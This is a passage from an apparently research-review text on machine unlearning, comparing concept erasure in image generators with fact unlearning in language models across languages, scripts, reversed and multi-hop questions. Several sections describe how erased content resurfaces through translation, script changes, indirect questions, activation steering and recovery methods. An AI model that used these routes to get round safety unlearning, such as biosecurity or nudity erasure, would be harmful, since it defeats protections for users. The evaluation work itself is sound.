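With these changes, a classifier recognised churches in 11% of the images and Van Gogh's style in 8%, down from 100% for both. On 1,539 prompts that suggest nudity, often indirectly, the number of images with nudity fell from 888 to 382. The nudity edit also increased the generated images' distance from real photographs (FID) from 25.4 to 50.4.

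Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, retested EAR on Janus-Pro and found it much less reliable. After they used EAR to erase Coca-Cola, the brand still appeared in 86% of images, compared with 88% before. They attribute part of the problem to how EAR compares predictions with and without the concept. The two sets of predictions come from separately generated images, which soon have little in common, so the difference between the predictions reflects much more than the concept.

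Obliviate generates one image from the concept's prompt and uses it for both predictions. At each patch, the original model predicts the next token from the same unfinished image, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The no-prompt reference is therefore based on an image that already contains the concept. Garber and Tirer tried to prevent this in text, but it helped here. On Liquid, another model of this type, the share of images with nudity on a set of adversarial prompts fell from 92% to 3%. The share of images with Coca-Cola fell to 5% on Liquid, 4% on a third model, Emu3-Gen, and 0.2% on Janus-Pro, with little loss of image quality on Liquid and Janus-Pro.

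Shakibania and colleagues explain that without the prompt, the model tends to drift towards neutral content even if the unfinished image has begun to show the concept. They add that many different image tokens can continue a picture in nearly the same way, whereas a word often leaves few options for the next one. For example, the missing name after "Hsiao" is nearly fixed, but the patch that follows a patch of red could belong to a drinks can, a car or a coat.

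But Obliviate also uses negative guidance, which MDU doesn't. Suppose the unfinished output alone gives the concept a probability of 60%, and adding the prompt raises this to 90%. The target would be 60% for MDU at τ = 1, but 20% for Obliviate with η = 1, because Obliviate subtracts the prompt's effect from the reference. Negative guidance can therefore tolerate some contamination, as long as the prompt makes a difference. If the visible words alone bring the probability of a fact to 99%, the prompt can add almost nothing, so there is little to subtract.

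### Medium, process or pathway

The results from Janus-Pro and Liquid weaken the claim that prompt-keyed erasure needs a text-conditioning bottleneck. Neither model has one, yet Obliviate still removed a brand using only the phrase "Coca-Cola logo". A longer description of the logo's lettering and colours worked much worse, leaving the brand in 91% of Emu3-Gen's images. For nudity, a fuller description worked better, reducing Emu3-Gen's average detection rate from 28% to 5%. How well one name covers a concept seems to depend at least as much on the concept as on the architecture. However, as in ELM, the lack of a separate text-conditioning pathway means that any edit changes shared weights.

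Concept erasure can also fail in models that have a text pathway. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it on Infinity, which generates an image autoregressively at increasing resolutions but receives the prompt through cross-attention. When they applied the diffusion loss directly, the images collapsed because errors at a coarse resolution carried over into every finer one. They solved this by giving both versions of the model the tokens of an image generated without the concept. Even with this correction, UCE, which edits only cross-attention, reduced the share of images with recognisable churches only from 94.2% to 92.8%. ESD-x reduced it to 3.8%, but accuracy on other objects fell from 76.0% to 58.1%. This version of ESD-x also trained feed-forward layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text pathway. It does show that generating an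 image in dependent stages causes problems even when the text pathway is present.

For text, the medium appears to matter more than the generation process. LLaDA generates text by diffusion, yet its reference is still contaminated, as ELM's would be without its novice prefix. Diffusion makes the problem easier to fix, though, because LLaDA can still predict every position when the whole answer is masked. A GPT-type model has little basis for a comparable prediction without the preceding words.

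Other differences could partly explain these results. The image studies remove one broad concept and count the pictures in which a classifier finds it, while TOFU tests hundreds of exact facts. A picture without a Coca-Cola logo counts as a success whatever else it shows, but a partly correct name still leaks information. The text encoders also differ. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, hiding the value vectors of the words that describe the subject was enough to remove Snoopy from Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP. The same kind of edit didn't reliably remove concepts from FLUX, whose T5 encoder spreads the meaning over the whole prompt.

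TOFU may also exaggerate the problem in text. Following the recipe from the MDU paper, Garber and Tirer trained LLaDA on the invented facts for 1,000 rounds, so half a name may predict the other half more strongly than it would for a fact learned in ordinary pretraining. Dream's developers started from the weights of an autoregressive model, so it is not a pure example of text diffusion.

None of these experiments includes a model that generates text but receives the prompt through a separate encoder and cross-attention, as the original transformer did for translation. Erasing the same facts from such a model and from a decoder-only model of similar size and training would much more directly separate the effect of how the prompt reaches the model from the effect of generating text instead of images.

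## The same question in other words, scripts and languages

Prompt-keyed erasure relies on one name covering all requests for a concept. This can fail in image generators even in simple cases. For example, one edit removed "a bird" but still allowed "a red bird". With a language model, users have many more ways to request the same content. They can reword a question, write it in another script, translate it, or ask for the answer in a different language.

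The broadest test of these routes is the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, a benchmark that Skow and colleagues released in September 2026. The question and the answer can each use any of 174 combinations of language and script, so one fact has 30,276 possible routes before any rewording. Skow and colleagues scored a selection of these routes, mostly by changing the language of the question, the answer or both.

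### Measuring the access that remains

Most of the facts are about the invented authors in TOFU. Skow and colleagues taught these facts to three small multilingual models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained a separate copy of each model in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models, and applied three unlearning methods to each one. The benchmark has 287 unlearned models in total, including 44 versions of Tiny Aya that had learned the facts in three languages at once.

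The basic score is the average probability that a model gives to each token of the correct answer when it can see the correct tokens before it. This score is hard to interpret alone, because a model can give a correct answer some probability without having learned the fact, for example by guessing a birthplace from a name. Skow and colleagues therefore trained a reference model for each case on the same material without the forget set, and calculated the residual access:

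R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_taught − p_reference)

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 in the model that learned the fact, 0.10 in the reference model and 0.30 after unlearning. The residual access is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. A value of 0% means that the unlearned model does no better than one that never saw the fact, and 100% means that unlearning had no effect.

Comparing methods fairly also requires a common stopping point. A method that runs longer may appear to spread better to other languages only because it has damaged the whole model. One that stops early may seem to protect other knowledge because the model has hardly forgotten anything. Skow and colleagues saved each model at short intervals and used the first version that had lost at least 95% of its access on average across the languages used for unlearning, and at least 90% in each. Because this roughly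 matches the amount of forgetting in those languages, differences in the other languages reflect how far it spread.

### Wording and script

Changing the wording within one language had a modest effect. In one example, Skow and colleagues asked an unlearned model for the name of an author born in Baku on a certain date. The correct answer scored 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me", and 0.621 when it began with "What is" and gave the date before the city.

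Both figures were measured after unlearning, so the gap may have existed before. For each kind of paraphrase, Skow and colleagues counted how often the model scored the correct answer higher than it did with other paraphrases of the same question. Paraphrases that changed the sentence type, for example from a question to a command, won 53.7% of these comparisons before unlearning and 58.1% afterwards. Those that changed a modal verb won the most after unlearning, 67.6%, but this was down from 77.7% before. Much of the difference between wordings after unlearning therefore reflects how easily the model answered each one beforehand.

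Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found even less effect. They unlearned facts using one version of each question and then tested three rewordings. Scores on the forgotten facts changed by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points, so rewording rarely brought a fact back. But scores on facts that the models should have kept fell by up to 20.7 points, which suggests that the rewordings were harder in general and could have hidden some recovery. Both studies used ordinary paraphrases, which are not the hardest test of this assumption, since altering the text around biosecurity questions had recovered most of the answers lost to ELM.

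Script made a much larger difference. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions in Roman letters, with the answers kept in Devanagari. For a question about the genre in which an invented author writes, unlearning lowered the score from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. Both versions used the same Hindi words, but the tokeniser splits the two spellings into different tokens.

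The effect appeared with other questions too. In 16 runs on two model families, unlearning in either script suppressed the answers much more strongly when the test questions used the same script. Skow and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested suppress particular forms of a question rather than its meaning. Their conclusion fits the script results better than the paraphrase results, where forgetting mostly carried over to new wordings.

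Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, also found that script matters. With the most successful method they tested, unlearning in English spread better to Hindi in Roman letters than to Hindi in Devanagari. Romanised Hindi shares an alphabet with English, but not a vocabulary.

### How forgetting spreads between languages

The main results from the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor concern models that learned facts in one language and unlearned them in the same language. Skow and colleagues compared three methods:

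- GradDiff raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
- SimNPO treats the forget-set answers as responses to avoid and lowers their probability.
- RMU, which the ELM study used for comparison, disrupts the model's internal activations.

The first three rows give the average share of access removed, and the last row gives the average for whichever language kept the most.

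| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the same language | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Removed with only the question in another language | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Removed with question and answer in another language | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Access left in the worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

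All three methods met the target in the language of unlearning, but the share of other languages in which models lost at least 90% of their access ranged from 18% to 71%. RMU would have looked the most complete in a test of the original language alone, although its effect spread the least to other languages. GradDiff's 110.5% means that its models gave the correct answers a lower probability than models that had never seen them, so it overshot in many languages.

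Translating only the question recovered little of the unlearned information, but translating the answer as well often recovered more. This suggests that questions in different languages draw on much the same stored information, and that unlearning partly affects how the model expresses the answer.

The figures for other languages are shares of a gain that was often small. Teaching the facts in one language raised the score by an average of 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question changed language, and by 0.09 when both the question and answer did. Skow and colleagues counted 54% of the other languages as having gained access to the facts, and 30% for Llama. A language could qualify with a gain of 0.05 over the reference model, and half of that is a very small probability.

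Some of the languages that kept the most access were common ones. After RMU, Russian kept the most in 27 of the 70 models that Skow and colleagues compared, and English did in 10. A developer who checked only languages with little training text would have missed these cases.

### Facts learned in Turkish and unlearned in English

In Skow and colleagues' main comparison, the model always unlearned facts in the language in which it had learned them. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) varied the languages of learning, unlearning and the test question separately. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. To unlearn the facts about two authors at a time, they trained a model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the correct answers. A separate language model then judged whether each new answer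 meant the same as the correct one, with scores given here from 0 to 100.

One row of their results for Qwen covers a model that learned the facts in Turkish and unlearned them in English:

| Language of the question | Turkish | English | Russian | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Change | −55 | −10 | −6 | −2 | −1 |
| After unlearning | 44 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

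The model could answer almost every question in Turkish but hardly any in the other languages. Unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score by more than half. Unlearning in Turkish lowered that score by 95 points, in German by 29, in Chinese by 17 and in Russian by 16.

The small changes in the Chinese and German columns are weak evidence of how well forgetting spreads. The German score could fall by at most five points, so a one-point drop could mean that transfer was weak or that the model had never been able to answer in German.

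Training on English questions affected the model's answers in Turkish, even though it could barely answer the English questions. Xiang and colleagues tested one explanation by asking in English but telling the model to reply in Turkish, which raised its score by 33 points. The model could therefore retrieve many of the facts when asked in English, but had difficulty expressing them in English. Models that had learned the facts in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when they could reply in English.

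Language pairs with a larger gain from changing the reply language also tended to show stronger transfer of unlearning (correlation 0.50). This supports the idea that questions in different languages share internal representations, so unlearning in one language can disturb those used for another. However, at least half of the variation must have other causes.

Script appears to be one factor in how easily forgetting spreads between languages. It spread more easily between English, German and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet, than between English and Chinese. An author's name looks much the same in all three Latin-script languages, so if the model learned to reply evasively whenever the name appeared in one of them, the name could trigger the same reply in the others. This would be a form of prompt-keyed erasure, and it would account for part of the pattern without any change to the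 shared representations.

The effect also depended on direction. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish-taught model's performance in Turkish by 55 points, but unlearning in Turkish lowered the English-taught model's performance in English by only 16 points, with wide variation between sets of authors.

### Changes near the model's output

To see where unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues gave the model the same question in English and in another language. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors at the last token of each prompt. Before unlearning, the similarity stayed high through most of the network and dropped in the last layers, where the model prepares to produce words in a particular language. The drop was much smaller when they told the model to reply to both questions in English.

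After unlearning, the curve was almost the same in the early and middle layers and changed only in the later ones. Comparing the same question before and after unlearning showed a similar pattern, including for questions in English. Unlearning therefore seems to leave the representations shared across languages largely intact, while changing the layers that convert them into an answer.

In Stable Diffusion, ESD-x and UCE act where the prompt enters the image generator, whereas unlearning in these language models seems to act mostly where the model produces its answer. This would help explain why Skow and colleagues found more residual access when they changed the language of the answer as well as the question. An example from *μ²-Bench* (2026), another multilingual unlearning benchmark, fits the same explanation, because unlearning suppressed a word but left its meaning available. Before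 unlearning, a model that had memorised a text gave the English word "wolves", and afterwards its most probable word was "lobos", Spanish for wolves.

The layer analysis has limits, some of which Xiang and colleagues point out. A high cosine similarity does not show that the model has retrieved a fact, and the measure stays high even for unrelated questions. Plotting the vectors in two dimensions also revealed some changes in earlier layers. For Chinese questions, the unlearned model's vectors were clearly separate from the taught model's by layer 10. They did not return to where they had been before the model learned the facts, as they would have if unlearning had undone the learning. Xiang and colleagues also found that adjusting the model's internal activations while it answered could restore much of the forgotten material in several languages.

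### Why studies disagree about transfer

Other studies from 2026 disagree about how far forgetting spreads across languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues describe it as largely confined to the language used for unlearning. Lizzo and Heck report that most unlearning methods fail in other languages. Shao and colleagues report that scores for forgotten facts fell sharply in every language. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

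How well unlearning carries over to other languages seems to depend on the languages in which the model learned the facts. The clearest evidence comes from Skow and colleagues, who used SimNPO in two settings. When a model had learned the facts in one language and unlearned them in that language, it lost an average of 82% of its access to them in the others. Skow and colleagues also taught nine models the same facts separately in six languages. English was the best single language for unlearning in eight of the nine, yet it left 64–77% of the access in the other five languages. Unlearning a fact in English may therefore remove it in French if the model learned it only in English, but the fact can survive if the model also learned it in French.

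Xiang and colleagues saw something similar when they taught Qwen the facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning in English lowered the English score by 93 points, the Chinese score by 9 and the Russian score by 4. Unlearning carried over more between languages that share an alphabet. When the model had learned the facts in English, German and Turkish, unlearning in English lowered the German score by 49 points and the Turkish score by 53.

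Well-known facts usually appear in the training data in many languages, so the results for facts learned in several languages are probably the better guide to large commercial models, at least for famous people and events. For a private person whom only one website mentions, the results for facts learned in one language may be more relevant.

**The unlearning method and how long it runs.** Farashah and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model, Aya-Expanse, facts in ten languages and then unlearned two authors in one language at a time. They compared GradDiff, GradDiff-KL (which adds a KL term), and NPO (which SimNPO simplifies). The table gives the score for correct forget-set answers after unlearning in English.

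| Language of the question | Before | Never taught the forget set | GradDiff-KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

By Skow and colleagues' formula, residual access in French was about 3% after GradDiff-KL and 67% after NPO. On these figures, forgetting can spread almost completely from English to French, so it is hard to describe it as generally confined to one language. In Hindi, however, residual access was 72% even after GradDiff-KL.

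The methods differ partly because NPO had not finished in English, where it left 18% of the access. GradDiff-KL went further but did more damage. On English facts that the model should have kept, it lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.76, compared with 0.96 for NPO. Farashah and colleagues call the transfer "largely method-agnostic" because the same pairs of languages tended to show stronger or weaker effects under each method, but the amount of transfer differed between methods. A matched stopping rule like that of Skow and colleagues would have made it easier to separate the effect of the method from that of training length.

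Damage to other facts explains the strong transfer that Shao and colleagues found, which makes the result less encouraging. Their benchmark uses events from after the release of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and pairs each topic to be forgotten with a similar one that the model should keep. For example, a model might have to forget Hurricane Helene but remember Hurricane Milton. They taught the model both kinds of facts in ten languages, then applied unlearning in one language, with a retain set in that language only.

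Shao and colleagues measured how much of each correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. After NPO, the score for forgotten facts in the other nine languages fell from 0.77 to 0.11. They call this incomplete because the score was even lower in the language used for unlearning. But a model that had never learned these facts scored 0.21. By that standard, all six methods they tested, including NPO, removed more than necessary.

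Unlearning also damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. In the language of unlearning, where the retain set protected these facts, their score barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.74, but in the other languages it fell to 0.39. General ability suffered too, and accuracy on a multilingual reading test fell from 81% to 57%. Much of the apparent transfer was therefore general damage, and the retain set also worked mainly in its own language. This makes the language problem harder, because a developer may need translations of what the model should keep as well as of what it should forget.

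Shao and colleagues also tried to make a model forget a fact in one language while keeping it in the others, but none of the six methods worked. The methods' effects can therefore spread too little or too far, depending on the aim.

Skow and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, whereas Xiang and colleagues judged the meaning of answers that the model wrote. A fact may keep a fairly high probability in a language even if the model rarely writes it correctly in that language. Lizzo and Heck counted unlearning as successful if a statistical test gave a p-value above 0.1. This pass-or-fail test does not estimate how much access remains, so a method could remove most of the access and still fail. The only method that passed in other languages removes selected directions from the model's weights, which is closer to editing an internal representation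 of the concept than to training against a list of answers.

No simple rule about common and rare languages fits all the results on how unlearning spreads between languages. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning in English generally spread further than unlearning in less common languages. Farashah and colleagues found cases of the opposite, such as unlearning in Russian affecting English more than unlearning in English affected Russian. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left a score of only 0.01 in Bengali. Similar grammar helps to predict which languages affect each other, but Farashah and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.35–0.40).

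How well training in one language carries over to others may also depend on the kind of content. Farashah and colleagues also trained their model to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a national stereotype. Training in English alone reduced stereotyped answers in every language they tested. Declining one type of question may carry over more easily than forgetting a particular fact because it doesn't depend on translating a name or date.

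### Questions that never worked

A model's failure to answer a question after unlearning is evidence of forgetting only if it could answer the same question before. Reversed questions are the clearest example of questions it may never have been able to answer.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" do not learn that "B is A". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts, they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, some with the name first and some with the description first. One sentence stated that Daphne Barrington was the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. After such training, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

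Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that this limitation persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to the uneven frequency of words and facts in ordinary text. A few facts appear very often and in many forms, but most are rare, so a model may see them in only one order. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-3 show a milder version of the problem.

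Whether a model can recall a fact in reverse depends partly on how it learns. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, correctly answered about 80% of questions on one reversed task, while Llama answered none. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva and colleagues also improved performance on reversed questions by training models on text in both its normal order and a reversed order that kept names intact.

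An unlearning method can easily appear to have removed an answer that the model could never give. Suppose a model can name the film that Daphne Barrington directed, but could never name the film's director. Any unlearning method would score perfectly on a test that asks only for the director. If a model can answer in both directions, each may need to be unlearned separately. LLaDA, for example, lost an author's name but still gave her birthplace. The reversal results concern learning and don't by themselves show how often unlearning works in only one direction.

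Missing routes to a fact also weaken the case that language models are harder to edit than image generators. A developer who removes an obscure fact may have to deal with only one language and one direction. But nobody can tell from the architecture which routes a model has, so the developer has to test them both before and after unlearning.

### Adding languages to the forget set

An obvious reply to these results is that the forget sets were too narrow. If a model keeps a fact in Russian, the developer can add Russian questions to them. A similar approach helped in image generators, where erasing several variants of an object worked better than erasing one.

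The evidence partly supports this reply. Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning in every available language except one improved forgetting in the language left out, whichever it was. Skow and colleagues tested models that had learned facts in six languages. Unlearning in one language left, on average, 72–88% of the access to those facts in the other five, depending on the model and the set of languages. Unlearning in three languages left 17–52% in the other three.

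Using all six languages removed the most, but not everything. The table shows averages over nine models. Leakage is the share of forget-set questions for which the model gave the full answer, and gibberish is the share for which its answer was unreadable. The last column shows the drop in score on facts the model should have kept.

| Languages in the forget set | Full leakage | Gibberish | Damage to retained facts |
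|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Skow and colleagues present this as a reason not to unlearn in every language. The extra damage is mostly gibberish, which appeared more than five times as often as with English alone. Retained facts were damaged no more than with English alone, although a good choice of three languages damaged them less. A developer who cares mainly about preventing leaks might accept that damage. The number of translations may be the larger obstacle, since six languages are a small part of the 174 in the benchmark, and a complete forget set would also need different scripts.

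Skow and colleagues therefore propose COVER, a method for choosing a few languages in which unlearning should carry over to the rest. It uses harmless facts from the retain set, so the developer does not have to translate the forget set into every language first. For each pair of languages, it measures how similar the model's internal vectors are for a question and its translation, then subtracts the similarity to the closest question with a different meaning. The difference is the margin. For example, if a question has a similarity of 0.80 to its translation and 0.65 to the closest question with a different meaning, the margin is 0.15. A large margin suggests that the model represents the two languages similarly.

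A simple version of COVER chooses languages so that, on average, each remaining language has at least one good match among them. The full version also learns from earlier unlearning runs how much weight to give weak matches, uneven coverage and support from several languages.

Choosing the languages that work best individually is less reliable, because their effects may overlap. For Qwen, the three best individual languages in one group were English, Spanish and Chinese. In one run, this combination left 55% of the access in Arabic, Japanese and Russian, more than any of the 19 other sets of three, while Arabic, Japanese and Spanish left 26%. But when Skow and colleagues examined written answers instead of probabilities, Qwen leaked the same share with its three best individual languages as with COVER's choice.

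In tests on new sets of facts about TOFU's authors, COVER reduced average residual access in the other languages by 7.8–27.3%, compared with the average over all possible sets of three languages. The largest reduction was for Tiny Aya, from 39% to 29%. The smallest was for Llama, from 49% to 45%, and it varied so much between training runs that it may not be reliable. For Llama, reusing the best set of languages from an earlier request worked considerably better than COVER.

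The gains were smaller on real text. Skow and colleagues taught Tiny Aya and Qwen a collection of news articles with human translations in eight languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. For prompts from the beginning of an article, COVER reduced residual access by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen. For prompts from the middle, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%.

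## Answers reached by reasoning from other facts

Some questions depend on the forgotten fact without asking for it directly, unlike paraphrases and translations of the original question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. A model that has unlearned his citizenship should presumably also be unable to say which continent his country of citizenship is in.

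The model could still arrive at "Europe" in several ways. It could use Louis Joseph's French citizenship as an intermediate step without writing it down. It could have lost that fact but retained where he was born and who his parents were, from which the model or its user could deduce his citizenship. Or it could write "Louis Joseph was French" while reasoning about the question, and then use those words like any other part of its input.

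If a model uses a fact without stating it, the fact is still in the network. A model can also deduce the answer after the fact is gone, which casts doubt on the assumption that a concept cannot be derived from what remains. When a model writes out its reasoning, this casts doubt on another assumption, that the text it generates does not call up the concept.

### Questions that never name the forgotten fact

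Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, ran an early test with multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, an existing dataset for research on editing facts. Each question joins two to four facts, so that the answer to one is the subject of the next. For example, "Tesla's chief executive is Elon Musk" and "Elon Musk was born in Pretoria" become "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", which doesn't mention Musk. Choi and colleagues unlearned about 500 single facts and then asked the multi-hop questions that depend on them.

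After unlearning with NPO and a retain set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still ranked the correct answer first for 66.8% of the unlearned facts, down from 99.2%. On multi-hop questions that depend on those facts, its score fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. Its score on multi-hop questions unrelated to the forget set also fell, from 98.3% to 95.4%, so forgetting accounts for only about five points of the 8.1-point drop on the dependent questions. The contrast was sharper in Phi-3.5-Mini, a smaller model, whose score on the unlearned facts fell from 89.1% to 36.6% while its score on the dependent questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%.

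Ranking the right answer first is easier than writing it. Llama's written answers to these multi-hop questions contained, on average, 29% of the correct wording both before and after unlearning. This stricter measure therefore also shows no forgetting, although it started from a low level.

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy called MUNCH, which splits a multi-hop question into direct ones, the kind on which unlearning works. The original model answers each question, and the program returns "I don't know" if the unlearned model is too uncertain about any of the answers. Because the original model stays in use, MUNCH restricts access to the fact without erasing it.

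Qian and colleagues extended the test in August 2026. Their program looks for two facts that share an entity, such as "Louis Joseph was a citizen of France" and "France is in Europe". It hides the shared entity and has GPT-4o write a question that doesn't mention it. Another language model splits the question back into its parts to check that they match the original facts, and a further check rejects questions with more than one valid answer.

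Besides such chains, the benchmark has five types of question, each based on a pattern from logic. The examples in the table are invented. The figures are the percentages by which unlearning reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on each type, so a negative figure means accuracy rose.

| Type | Example | Task vector | NPO | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Of which country was Louis Joseph a citizen? | 59 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
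| Chain | On which continent did he hold citizenship? | 64 | 61 | 33 | −16 |
| Rule and case | If citizenship decides a person's passport, which one would he carry? | 53 | 63 | 7 | −55 |
| Other name | The direct question, with a nickname | 40 | 60 | 82 | 62 |
| Shared property | Which citizenship did he share with Victor Hugo? | 69 | 44 | 88 | 73 |
| Elimination | Which country remains if it was neither Spain nor Italy? | 35 | 31 | 81 | 71 |
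| Failed consequence | Could someone with no European citizenship be Louis Joseph? | 28 | 27 | 11 | −44 |

The type of question that was hardest to suppress differed by method. Answers reached by elimination were hard to suppress with NPO and task vectors, but not with RMU or attention shifting, which makes the model attend less to important words in the forget set. A developer who tests only direct questions and chains could therefore miss a large leak.

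Unlearning was not clearly less effective on chains than on direct questions. Qian and colleagues tested six methods on three models: Llama, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Unlearning reduced accuracy more on chains than on direct questions in 8 of the 18 cases, and less in the other 10. These results are less alarming than those in *Breaking Chains*. In some cases, such as RMU and attention shifting on Llama, the direct fact had also largely survived, so correct answers to indirect questions are unsurprising.

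Both studies also lack the kind of reference model that Skow and colleagues used, so their scores can make complete forgetting look incomplete. Suppose the original model answers 90% of continent questions correctly and a model without the facts would guess 30% correctly. Perfect unlearning would then produce a relative drop in accuracy of 67%, not 100%. Elimination questions may be affected even more, since excluding the alternatives can reveal the answer.

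Qian and colleagues also applied several recovery methods to the unlearned models. In most cases, these methods restored part of the knowledge, often more of it through multi-hop questions than through direct ones.

### How reliably models combine facts in silence

Language models often fail at silent reasoning even without unlearning. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted MQuAKE questions by whether a model could recall each fact involved when asked about it separately. Llama 3 8B could recall both facts for 1,029 two-hop questions but answered only 609 (59%) of those questions correctly. The share was 41% for questions with three or four hops. GPT-J, an older model, scored 44% with two hops and 19% with four. As with reversed questions, evaluators therefore need to check whether a model can answer multi-hop questions before unlearning.

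A correct answer is ambiguous too, because a model can reach it by a shortcut. It might associate the name "Louis Joseph" directly with Europe, without going through France. Unlearning his citizenship would not break that association, so the answer "Europe" would not show that the citizenship fact remained in the model. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

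Liu and colleagues' own analysis supports the idea that models don't always take the steps in order. To see which entities each layer had already identified, they copied internal states from a multi-hop question into a different prompt and looked at what the model then wrote. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable from the last word of the question at about layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate entity became readable from the subject's name between layers 5 and 6. They suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once, and that some of these act like a hunch about the answer. They didn't see this reversal on two-hop questions, so the evidence is weaker for simple cases like the continent example.

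Researchers can separate reasoning from recall by training a model from scratch, because they control everything it has seen. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, did this with small GPT-2-type models and invented facts. They trained the models on single facts and on two-step questions built from some of those facts, but withheld certain combinations for the test. If no training question had asked for the continent of Louis Joseph's country, a model could not have memorised the answer and would have to combine the two facts.

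The models could answer a new question only if its second fact had already served as the second step in other training questions. In the continent example, the model would need practice with questions such as "Which continent is Victor Hugo's country in?" Seeing the plain statement that France is in Europe would not be enough, even though the model could repeat it. When Ye and colleagues removed chosen facts from the second step of all training questions, the models failed on those facts and did as well as before on the rest.

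They also found that a model trained only on two-step questions, with none of the single facts stated separately, still learned to answer new combinations. A developer who wants a model to unlearn a fact and searches the training data for sentences that state it could therefore miss the examples that taught it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, attribute the failures to what the layers learn to do. Their eight-layer model has identified the middle entity, France, by layer 5, and the upper layers still have to find its continent. But when the model learns "France is in Europe" as a single fact, the lower layers find "Europe" and the upper layers only convert it into an output word. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up the continent from an internal representation of France unless two-step training questions require it.

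To check this, Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the upper layers with a simple linear formula. It worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-step questions, which require more computation in the upper layers. They then built a model that passes its internal states through the same layers twice, so that the second step could use the lookup learned for the first. This model could answer every type of two-step question that the ordinary one had failed. The limitation therefore comes from the ordinary model's design, and a model that reuses its layers might have more ways to reach an erased fact without writing out the steps.

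Models need many more training examples to learn longer chains of reasoning. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-type models on 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor". The models answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly after training on about 20,000 of them, but needed about 200,000 questions for three hops and two million for four. This was mainly because the number of possible combinations of relations grows with each hop, from 20 × 20 = 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When the researchers fixed the first two relations, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. They also show that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops.

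If these results carry over to models trained on ordinary text, those models should be able to work out an erased fact silently, without writing out the steps, mainly when the second step is a common one. For example, people often write about which continent someone comes from, but rarely about the year someone's home town opened its museum. But all of these experiments used small models, and the strongest current models may combine facts silently far more often.

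A different control can be used on a finished model. Ye and colleagues took the internal state that seemed to represent the middle entity in one question and inserted it into another. For example, the state could come from a question about Louis Joseph's continent and go into one about the capital of a Japanese person's country. If the answer changes from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the state represented France in a form the model could use, because a shortcut from the name to "Europe" would not produce "Paris". Running this test after unlearning could show whether a model used the forgotten fact to reach its answer, which the accuracy scores from Choi and colleagues and Qian and colleagues cannot show.

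### Deducing a fact from what the model still knows

A fact can also be recoverable when no trace of it remains in the network. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has unlearned that Wyatt is her child may still contain the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who extracts those two facts can infer the third.

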